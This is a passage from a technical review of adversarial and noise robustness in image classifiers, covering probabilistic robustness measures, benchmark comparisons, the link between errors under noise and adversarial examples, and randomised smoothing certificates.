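High norms are hard to measure by plain sampling, because random samples almost never hit the perturbations that matter. Rice and colleagues instead drew samples with a preference for high-loss perturbations, increased that preference gradually, and took the geometric mean of the losses. For an ordinary MNIST network at q = 1,000, their method gave 4.46, while 2,000 plain samples gave 0.27. They report the following losses, for uniform noise and attacks with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on CIFAR-10:

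| Images | Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | PGD attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.043 | 0.160 | 1.42 | 4.46 | 11.65 |
| MNIST | Noise | 0.032 | 0.088 | 0.69 | 2.13 | 7.36 |
| MNIST | PGD | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.72 | 4.99 | 18.14 |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.49 | 3.14 | 14.24 |
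| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.41 |

Noise training gave the lowest average loss under noise. It also somewhat reduced the loss under attack, but that loss remained many times higher than with PGD training. On CIFAR-10 the PGD-trained network had the highest average loss under noise, 0.733. This is consistent with the upper bound, because the same network's worst loss was 1.41. The bound guarantees that a network with a low worst loss also has a low average loss, but another network can have a lower average.

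Training on the q-norm itself partly worked. An MNIST network trained at q = 1,000 had an average loss of 0.024 under noise, lower than that of any network in the table, and a loss of 1.65 under PGD. Its PGD loss was less than a quarter of the noise-trained network's but six times that of the PGD-trained one. On CIFAR-10, the number of samples needed made training difficult, and Rice and colleagues did not settle how best to do it.

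### Tolerating a small share of failures

In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022), Robey, Chamon and colleagues objected that using q in training takes a lot of computation and that q is hard to interpret, since nobody can tell what a norm of 50 means for a user. They proposed setting a tolerated failure probability, ρ. Their measure for each image is the smallest number that the loss exceeds on at most a fraction ρ of random perturbations. With ρ = 0.01, a classifier can fail on 1% of the perturbations of an image without raising this measure.

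At ρ = 0 the measure is the worst-case loss, ignoring perturbations that have zero probability. At ρ = ½ it is the median loss, which can differ from the average loss used in noise training. Robey and colleagues write that ρ = ½ recovers noise training when the noise is symmetric, because the noise's mean and median then coincide, but symmetric noise doesn't make the losses symmetric. If the loss is 0 for 60% of perturbations and 5 for the other 40%, the median is 0 and the average is 2.

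Their training algorithm avoids this problem by using the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance. Here, CVaR is the average loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations. With 100 sampled perturbations and ρ = 0.05, it averages the five highest losses. At ρ = 1 it is the noise-training objective, and as ρ approaches zero it approaches the worst-case loss.

The logistic regression example shows how much these measures can differ. The values below are losses for the same image and budget as before.

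| Measure | Loss |
| --- | --- |
| Average under noise (q = 1) | 0.107 |
| Level exceeded by 1% of noise (ρ = 0.01) | 0.164 |
| Level exceeded by one sample in a million | 0.255 |
| Norm with q = 100 | 0.39 |
| Norm with q = 1,000 | 2.3 |
| Worst case | 7.6 |

Even with a tolerance of one in a million, the loss is close to the average and far from the worst case. Uniform noise has less than a 1 in 10²⁶ chance of changing this image's label, while FGSM changes it every time.

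Robey and colleagues proved a general version of this for two normally distributed classes and noise drawn uniformly from a Euclidean ball. They compared the best probabilistically robust linear classifier with the most accurate classifier on clean data. For any ρ above zero, the robust classifier's extra error shrinks like 1/√d as the number of inputs d grows, but at ρ = 0 it doesn't shrink. They present this as an advantage because, when d is large, a classifier can be robust to nearly all perturbations with almost no loss of accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the claim.

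The same calculation shows why the requirement is so easy to meet. In a 784-dimensional ball, only 1% of random points lie further than about 8% of the radius from the center in a given direction. Ignoring that 1% of perturbations therefore reduces how far an attacker can move an input toward a linear classifier's decision boundary by about 92%. For a photograph with 150,528 values, the reduction is more than 99%.

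Their CIFAR-10 results fit this. The table uses a max-norm budget of 8/255, and its last column gives the share of test images that the network classified correctly under at least 99% of noise samples.

| Training | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, PGD | Correct under 99% of noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Uniform noise | 94.21% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 47.07% | 82.32% |
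| CVaR | 93.82% | 0.71% | 88.55% |

CVaR training did best against noise and kept nearly all of its ordinary accuracy, but it gave no protection against PGD. The noise-trained baseline looks weak, because training on noise should at least help against the same noise, and here it made no difference. On MNIST, CVaR training had 26% accuracy under PGD, compared with 94% for PGD training. Lowering ρ raised accuracy under attack and reduced ordinary accuracy, which is the intended trade-off.

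Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues (2023), in *It begins with a boundary*, found a flaw in the definition. The measure depends only on the noisy points around an image and gives the image itself no weight. A classifier can therefore mislabel a training image without penalty if it labels most of the surrounding points correctly, for instance when a thin spike of the wrong class's region extends to the image. The worst-case loss can never be below the ordinary loss, but this measure can be, so its solutions don't necessarily lie between those of ordinary and adversarial training.

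Their repair counts an image as a failure if the classifier gets it wrong or if more than a fraction ρ of its perturbations are misclassified. The total error is then the ordinary error plus a penalty for correctly classified images near the decision boundary, much like the split between natural and boundary error in TRADES. The repair is easy to make and removes the problem, whether or not trained networks ever produce such spikes.

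### Adversarial training tested on random noise

The 2014 upper-bound claim suggests that adversarial training should also protect against noise. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 229 models on seven datasets and concluded that adversarial training usually beats methods designed for random noise, even on random noise.

That conclusion depends heavily on the denominator. *PRBench* counts only images that a model classifies correctly without noise, whereas Robey's group counted all test images. Multiplying *PRBench*'s figures by ordinary accuracy gives the approximate share of all images, which the last column shows for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform with a limit of 0.03, and an image passes if the model correctly classifies at least 99% of its noisy samples. The attack is a 20-step version of Carlini and Wagner's.

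| Training | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy under attack | Passes, of images first classified correctly | Passes, of all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.8% | 85% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.02% | 94.9% | 89% |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.6% | 83% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 49.2% | 98.0% | 82% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 47.4% | 98.2% | 85% |

PGD training clearly beats noise training on the benchmark's own measure. Noise training does better when all images are counted, because the PGD-trained network gets more images wrong to begin with. Noise training is therefore the better choice for getting correct answers under mild noise. It was also faster, taking 3 seconds per pass through the data compared with 30 for PGD.

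Robey's measure compares each answer with the true label, so a model that stays wrong under noise gets no credit. *PRBench* defends its denominator as a way to withhold that credit, which Robey's measure already does. In the published tables, no method's score exceeds its ordinary accuracy, as one would expect if the scores were calculated using Robey's definition.

Under stronger noise, adversarial training did better than training on uniform noise. With a limit of 0.12, four times larger, the PGD-trained network kept 94.9% of its correct answers on average, while the network trained on uniform noise kept 70.5%. Their accuracies over all images were about 80% and 66%. Training on Gaussian noise instead of uniform noise also gave about 80%, so the choice of training noise explains much of the difference.

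The CVaR network also shows the danger of relying on one attack to measure robustness. It had 33% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0% under the Carlini and Wagner attack, which suggests that PGD missed adversarial examples because the network's gradients were misleading.

AT-PR, a method from 2025, adapts adversarial training to random noise. It runs PGD from several starting points and trains on the adversarial example with the largest surrounding region in which every point is misclassified, because large regions of error matter most for robustness to noise. Models trained this way were as robust to noise as those trained with PGD, more accurate on ordinary inputs, and slightly less robust to attack. Each training pass took 160 seconds.

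### A 2026 method that reduces to noise training

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, aimed to improve accuracy under noise by training on perturbed images, drawn from a distribution that favours those that are close to the original and have a high loss. Their method then gives less weight to samples with a higher loss, to limit the influence of extreme examples.

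They derived it by maximising a lower bound on the probability that a classifier withstands noise. The part of the bound they maximise is a constant minus a multiple of the average loss under Gaussian noise, so maximising it is ordinary noise training. One of their theorems confirms this by showing that the weighted gradient converges to the average gradient under noise as the number of samples grows, because the weights exactly cancel the preference for high losses.

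The version they ran differs in using one perturbation per image and nearly equal weights. They give a smoothing factor of 0.001, so two images whose losses differ by 5 get weights that differ by only 0.5%. In practice the method is close to plain training on randomised adversarial examples, which explains why it keeps some resistance to attack.

| Network and images | Training | Accuracy, no noise | Accuracy, PGD | Correct answers kept under the strongest noise |
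| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 77.03% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | New method | 82.44% | 32.53% | 80.62% |
| Wide network, CIFAR-100 | PGD | 49.55% | 24.04% | 58.99% |
| Wide network, CIFAR-100 | New method | 49.95% | 17.26% | 67.12% |

The new method did better than PGD training under noise and worse under attack. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir credit part of the gain to the weights, because removing them lowered the last figure from 67.12% to 63.98%. But the weights are so close to equal that they seem unlikely to make a three-point difference, and removing them changed nothing for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Variation between training runs may explain the difference.

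In the same experiments, a wide CIFAR-100 network trained on FGSM examples had 0% accuracy under PGD attack and also did poorly under noise. Under the weakest noise tested, it kept only 39% of its correct answers, compared with 92% after PGD training.

The comparison lacks the most informative baseline, a network trained on Gaussian noise. Training on Gaussian noise follows from the theory behind the method and requires no attack during training. If this baseline performed as well as the new method under noise, searching for high-loss perturbations would help only by making the network partially resistant to attack, and PGD training already provides more resistance.

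## Whether errors under noise and adversarial examples have one cause

Networks trained on mild random noise can cope with that noise and still fail almost every time under attack, so many researchers treat noise and attacks as different problems. Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, point out that several methods for making networks robust to noise had failed against attacks. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the two kinds of error come from the same fault. They argue that if a network misclassifies even a small share of heavily noisy images, adversarial examples nearby should not be surprising.

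### The √n gap between random and worst-case perturbations

Suppose an image lies a Euclidean distance D from the boundary of a linear classifier. An attacker can reach the boundary with a perturbation of length D by moving straight towards it. A random direction in n dimensions typically has only about 1/√n of its length pointing towards the boundary, so random noise needs a length of about D√n to reach it. In the logistic regression example with 784 weights of 0.05, an image with a lead of 5 is 3.6 from the boundary. Noise would need a length of about 100 to cross it, but two legal 784-pixel images are at most 28 apart.

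Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied attackers between these extremes, who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of m dimensions. Such an attacker needs a perturbation of length about D√(n/m). With 1% of the dimensions, that is only about ten times the length of the shortest one that works without this restriction, and it may still be invisible in a photograph. They tested the formula on four convolutional networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, with 1,000 images for each. For subspaces with 1% to 100% of the dimensions, the measured lengths averaged 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted ones.

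They also proved the formula, up to constant factors, for curved boundaries that are flat enough. A boundary qualifies if, at every point, a ball with a radius of at least 5n/m times D fits on each side without crossing it. For a single random direction and a photograph with 150,528 values, the radius must be more than 750,000 times D. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition, since Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curves around CIFAR-10 images. The formula probably works anyway because the boundary bends sharply in only a few directions, which random perturbations mostly miss. Two-dimensional slices along random directions showed little curvature, except where the boundaries between different classes met.

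Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, needed only the weaker condition that the boundary near an image lies between two parallel planes. They measured the scale at which noise changes the label 1.5% of the time. They fitted one constant to a linear MNIST classifier and used it to predict the noise tolerance of VGG-19, a deep ImageNet network. The predictions were accurate for several kinds of noise.

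For the max norm, the gap between noise and attacks depends on how evenly the classifier's weights are spread. Franceschi and colleagues show that the gap is proportional to ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. This ratio is √n when all the weights have the same size and about 0.8√n when they are random. For a classifier that uses only one pixel, the ratio is 1, so noise and attacks of similar size are about equally dangerous however many other pixels the image has.

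### From an error rate to a distance

The same geometry lets Ford and colleagues calculate the distance to the nearest error from the error rate in noise. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The part of the noise that points towards a linear classifier's boundary is also normally distributed, with the same standard deviation σ, whatever the number of inputs. The classifier makes an error when this part exceeds D, so its error rate is

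μ = Φ(−D/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Solving for the distance gives

D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If the error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, noise of this strength has a typical length of 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. A 1% error rate therefore implies an adversarial example more than 20 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

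The error rate depends strongly on σ. With the boundary still 0.23 away, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the error rate to 12%, while halving σ to 0.05 lowers the rate to about two in a million. Someone who tested the classifier only with mild noise would therefore think it almost perfect.

This explains much of the evidence that noise and attacks are different problems. Uniform noise of up to 8/255 per value has a standard deviation of 0.018. A linear classifier can correctly classify 99% of copies of an image with this noise if its boundary is only 0.042 from the image in Euclidean distance. An attacker with the same max-norm budget can move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74. A single nearby boundary could therefore explain why Robey and colleagues' CVaR-trained network did well under this noise but failed under PGD.

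### How closely real networks follow the formula

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks trained with and without noise, and on Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the line for a linear classifier. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, and its errors were further away than the formula predicts.

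Individual images fit the formula less closely. In one CIFAR-10 example, a network classified 0.21% of noisy copies as "frog" at σ = 0.04. From that rate, the formula predicts a frog error at a distance of 0.115 (the paper prints 0.081), and PGD found one at 0.159. For a photograph of a panda, the formula predicted a "miniature poodle" error at 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that could target any wrong class found an "indri", a kind of lemur, only 0.024 away. A flat boundary that close would put 38% of the noisy copies on the wrong side. Either the network already often misclassified noisy copies of this panda, or the indri region is much thinner than the formula assumes.

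### The isoperimetric bound

For noisy images, one part of the argument needs no assumption about the network. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a classic theorem about the normal distribution, implies that if a network misclassifies a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of those copies lie within

−σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

of an error. This is the same expression as before. A flat boundary puts the errors as far from the typical noisy copy as any boundary can, so curving it can only bring them closer.

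The theorem concerns attacks that start from a noisy image, but adversarial examples normally start from a clean one. Suppose a network is correct at every point within 5.71 of a CIFAR-10 image and wrong at every point farther away. At σ = 0.1, it misclassifies about 1% of noisy copies. The typical noisy copy is only 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image is 5.71 from one, which is 25 times as far as it would be from a flat boundary with the same error rate. For clean images, Ford and colleagues' conclusion therefore depends on the finding that boundaries are roughly flat.

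They estimated the median distance from noisy images to the nearest error for five networks and found it already close to the theoretical maximum. Reshaping the boundary can therefore make noisy images only slightly safer, and a defence has to reduce the error rate in noise. At σ = 0.6, the median distance can exceed 5 only if the error rate is below 10⁻¹⁵.

### Training against one kind of error and testing on the other

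If noise errors and adversarial examples have the same cause, training against either should help with both. Ford and colleagues found that it usually did. Adversarial training improved accuracy on noisy inputs, and training on Gaussian noise moderately improved robustness to attack. The 2014 experiments on MNIST had found almost no such benefit.

The researchers also tested CIFAR-10 networks on a benchmark of image corruptions. For the noise-trained networks, they used training images with random noise levels between zero and the maximum shown.

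| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise, σ up to 0.1 | Noise, σ up to 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average over the benchmark | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% | 74.7% |
| Speckle noise | 62.8% | 81.8% | 91.1% | 84.6% |
| Strongest fog | 76.6% | 44.2% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| Strongest loss of contrast | 85.7% | 55.3% | 19.4% | 18.0% |

Both kinds of training improved accuracy on noisy images but greatly reduced it on images with fog or low contrast. Fog and loss of contrast change many pixels together, unlike independent noise. The shared fault therefore doesn't extend to every kind of damaged image. The benefit of noise training can also be very specific. An ImageNet network trained on noise had 57% accuracy on images with the strongest Gaussian noise, but only 10% on the benchmark's published versions, which had also gone through JPEG compression.

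Networks trained on heavy noise still make errors on noisy images. At σ = 0.15, a CIFAR-10 network reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images. At σ = 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%. Even at σ = 0.1, for about 40% of test images, a noise-trained network misclassified at least 0.1% of the noisy copies. By the formula, each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31, well below the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5.

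Ford and colleagues suggest testing new defences on noisy images as a quick check. Several published ImageNet defences had only masked their gradients, and none of these improved accuracy on images with Gaussian noise.

Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network is an exception. It resisted max-norm attacks very well, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Under noise that corrupts a fifth of the pixels, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. It did better than the ordinary network only on randomly warped digits.

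The pixel thresholds that protect this network against changes of up to 0.3 work less well against Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.3, the noise pushes about 5% of black pixels over a threshold of 0.5. A network that is far from linear can therefore be robust to attack but less robust to noise, at least if the noise can exceed the attacker's budget.

### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

Randomised smoothing uses a network's accuracy in noise to build a new classifier that provably resists attacks. It works with any base network:

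1. Make many copies of the input and add fresh Gaussian noise to each.
2. Classify every copy with the base network.
3. Return the class with the most votes.
4. Use the vote shares to calculate a radius within which no perturbation can change the answer.

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (2018), by Lecuyer and colleagues, gave the first guarantee of this kind. It borrowed its mathematics from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much one person's data can affect a published result. Li and colleagues then proved a larger radius. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the largest radius that the vote shares alone can justify. If the top class receives a share p of the votes and the runner-up receives the rest, that radius is

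R = σ Φ⁻¹(p).

With 99% of the votes at σ = 0.1, R is 0.23, the same number as in Ford and colleagues' example. Here, the formula from Lecuyer and colleagues certifies 0.055, and the formula from Li and colleagues certifies 0.19.

To prove the result, Cohen and colleagues looked for the base classifier that would lose the most votes when an attacker moves the input. Among all classifiers that give the top class a share p at the original input, the worst is a linear one whose boundary is perpendicular to the attacker's perturbation. After a perturbation of length r, it still gives the original class a share of

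Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

With σ = 0.1, a 99% share of the votes falls to 91% after a perturbation of 0.1, 63% after 0.2, and 50% after 0.23. Any other base network that starts at 99% keeps at least as many votes, so a perturbation smaller than 0.23 can't change the majority.

Ford and colleagues use the formula to estimate where the base network's nearest error lies, and the estimate can be wrong if the boundary is curved. Cohen and colleagues use it to prove a result about the majority vote, whatever the shape of the boundary. The base network may still have an adversarial example much closer than 0.23, because one wrong answer hardly affects the vote. For a linear base classifier with two classes, smoothing changes none of the answers, and R is the exact distance to the classifier's boundary.

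Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, analysed a simpler defence that adds noise once and returns the network's answer without a vote. An attack with a Euclidean budget of r can lower the defence's expected accuracy by at most 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.5, the limit is 38 percentage points. This guarantee holds for any network, but it is useful only if the network is accurate under noise.

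### Why the base network has to learn from noise

The guarantee holds however the base network was trained, but a network that classifies noisy images poorly gets too few correct votes to certify anything. Noisy images are far from any that an ordinary network saw in training. Ford and colleagues found that an ordinary ImageNet network correctly classified 40.3% of images with Gaussian noise, averaged over five noise strengths, while a network trained with noise correctly classified 67.5%.

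Cohen and colleagues therefore trained each base network at the noise level it would face in the vote. Using a different level lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise in training seemed to do more harm than too much. Li and colleagues added a penalty for giving different answers on clean and noisy copies of an input, much like the second term of TRADES with noise in place of the attack. They don't claim that this training protects a network by itself, and noise at prediction time is still essential.

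Cohen and colleagues report these results on CIFAR-10. Each entry under a radius is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier got right and could certify at that Euclidean distance.

| Noise σ | No attack | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
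| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. The zeros occur because the number of votes limits the radius. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies and allowed a 0.1% chance that a certificate is wrong. Even if all the copies agree, the true share of noisy copies that would agree could be slightly below 100%, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ.

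On ImageNet, the method certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. No other certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs at the time. Certifying one photograph took 110 seconds, while a prediction without a certificate needed 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds. The classifier abstains if the vote is too close, so an attacker who can't change the answer may still be able to make it abstain by moving the image near the edge of the certified ball.

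The certified accuracy of 43% at a radius of 0.5 is far below the 87% that the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench reached under AutoAttack with the same budget. The two figures come from different models, and the first is a lower bound on robust accuracy while the second is an upper bound. Some of the gap may also arise because certificates can understate robustness. Cohen and colleagues constructed a smoothed classifier that no perturbation can fool but whose certified radius is almost zero.

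Salman, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, combined smoothing with adversarial training by designing an attack on the smoothed classifier and training on the examples it produced. Their models consistently beat all earlier certified defences for the Euclidean norm on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The certificate still depends on the base classifier's accuracy on noisy copies of the input, so adversarial training must have improved that accuracy. This supports the idea that errors under noise and adversarial examples share a cause, but it also shows that training on noise alone is not the best way to correct it.

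### The limit for max-norm attacks

Gaussian smoothing protects a Euclidean ball of radius R around the input, and Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger region can be certified from the vote shares alone. A max-norm attack that changes each of n input values by up to ε can have a Euclidean length of ε√n, so the certificate covers max-norm attacks only up to ε = R/√n. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.5 covers changes of up to about 0.009 per value, or about 2.3/255.

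Covering the standard budget of 8/255 would require a radius of 1.74. In the table, certified accuracy is at most 14% even at a radius of 1.5, whereas the best accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 is 75%. For ImageNet photographs with 150,528 values, a budget of 4/255 requires a radius of 6.1. Certifying that radius with 100,000 votes would require noise with a standard deviation σ of at least 1.6, which is larger than the whole range from black to white.

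Higher resolution doesn't increase the certified max-norm radius, which is the Euclidean radius divided by √n for an input with n dimensions. If an image has twice as many pixels along each side, averaging every 2×2 block halves the standard deviation of the noise, so the classifier can tolerate twice the σ and certify twice the Euclidean radius. But √n also doubles, so the max-norm radius stays the same.

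Other noise distributions protect regions of other shapes. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes uneven noise that certifies regions longer in some directions than in others. Li and colleagues proved a guarantee for Laplace noise when the total size of the attacker's changes is limited.

### Certificates in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work tries to improve the base network's votes or reduce the computation that certificates require. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) studies a version of smoothing in which a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, cleans each copy before classification. *RRISE* (2026) trains a second model to estimate the vote share in one pass instead of thousands of noisy evaluations, with nearly the same certified accuracy.

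*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports the highest figures. When the sum of all changes to a CIFAR-10 image is limited to 0.5, its certified accuracy is 84.3%, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier method in its comparison. At a limit of 3.0, the figures are 76.1% and 29.2%. These limits are small, since changing a single value by half its range already reaches 0.5. The method calculates the effect of noise using a linear approximation of the network near the input. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee needs no such approximation, so the two kinds of certificate may not offer equally strong protection.

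The main alternative to smoothing for provable robustness is to build networks with a small Lipschitz constant. A single pass through such a network gives a certificate without sampling, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains in a review of ten years of this work. Critics objected that the approach did poorly on large datasets. *LipNeXt* (2026) scales it to ImageNet and to models with a billion weights, with certificates at Euclidean radii of 0.14 and 1. This progress did not depend on accuracy under noise.

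### What remains in dispute and how to test it

Both sides can accept the √n gap, the isoperimetric bound and the smoothing guarantee, because all three are theorems. They disagree about how much a network's errors in noise explain. The formula connects two measurements of the same boundary, but it doesn't explain why the boundary is there. In the earlier example of boundary tilting, the tilt reduced a typical input's distance to the boundary from 0.988 to 0.156. At σ = 0.1, this raises the error rate in noise from almost zero to 6%. The tilt causes both the noise errors and the adversarial example, and neither causes the other. Fragile features in the data could also cause both. Calling adversarial examples a "natural consequence" of noise errors is therefore reasonable if it means that one predicts the other, but too strong if it means that noise errors cause them.

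It is not yet known whether the prediction holds for the most robust networks, but researchers could find out with existing models. They could take a CIFAR-10 network from the top of RobustBench and select images on which strong attacks find no error within a distance of 0.5. If the boundary is roughly flat, the network should misclassify at most about 2.3% of copies of such an image with added noise of σ = 0.25, or somewhat more if several wrong classes are equally close. A much higher rate would mean that adversarial training had bent the boundary away from the image without removing the errors further out, as it did on MNIST.

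The reverse test would use a network trained on heavy noise. For images where it misclassifies 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.25, the nearest error should be about 0.58 away. If strong attacks regularly succeeded at a tenth of that distance, the network would have weaknesses that noise doesn't reveal, and noise and attacks would be different problems for that network.
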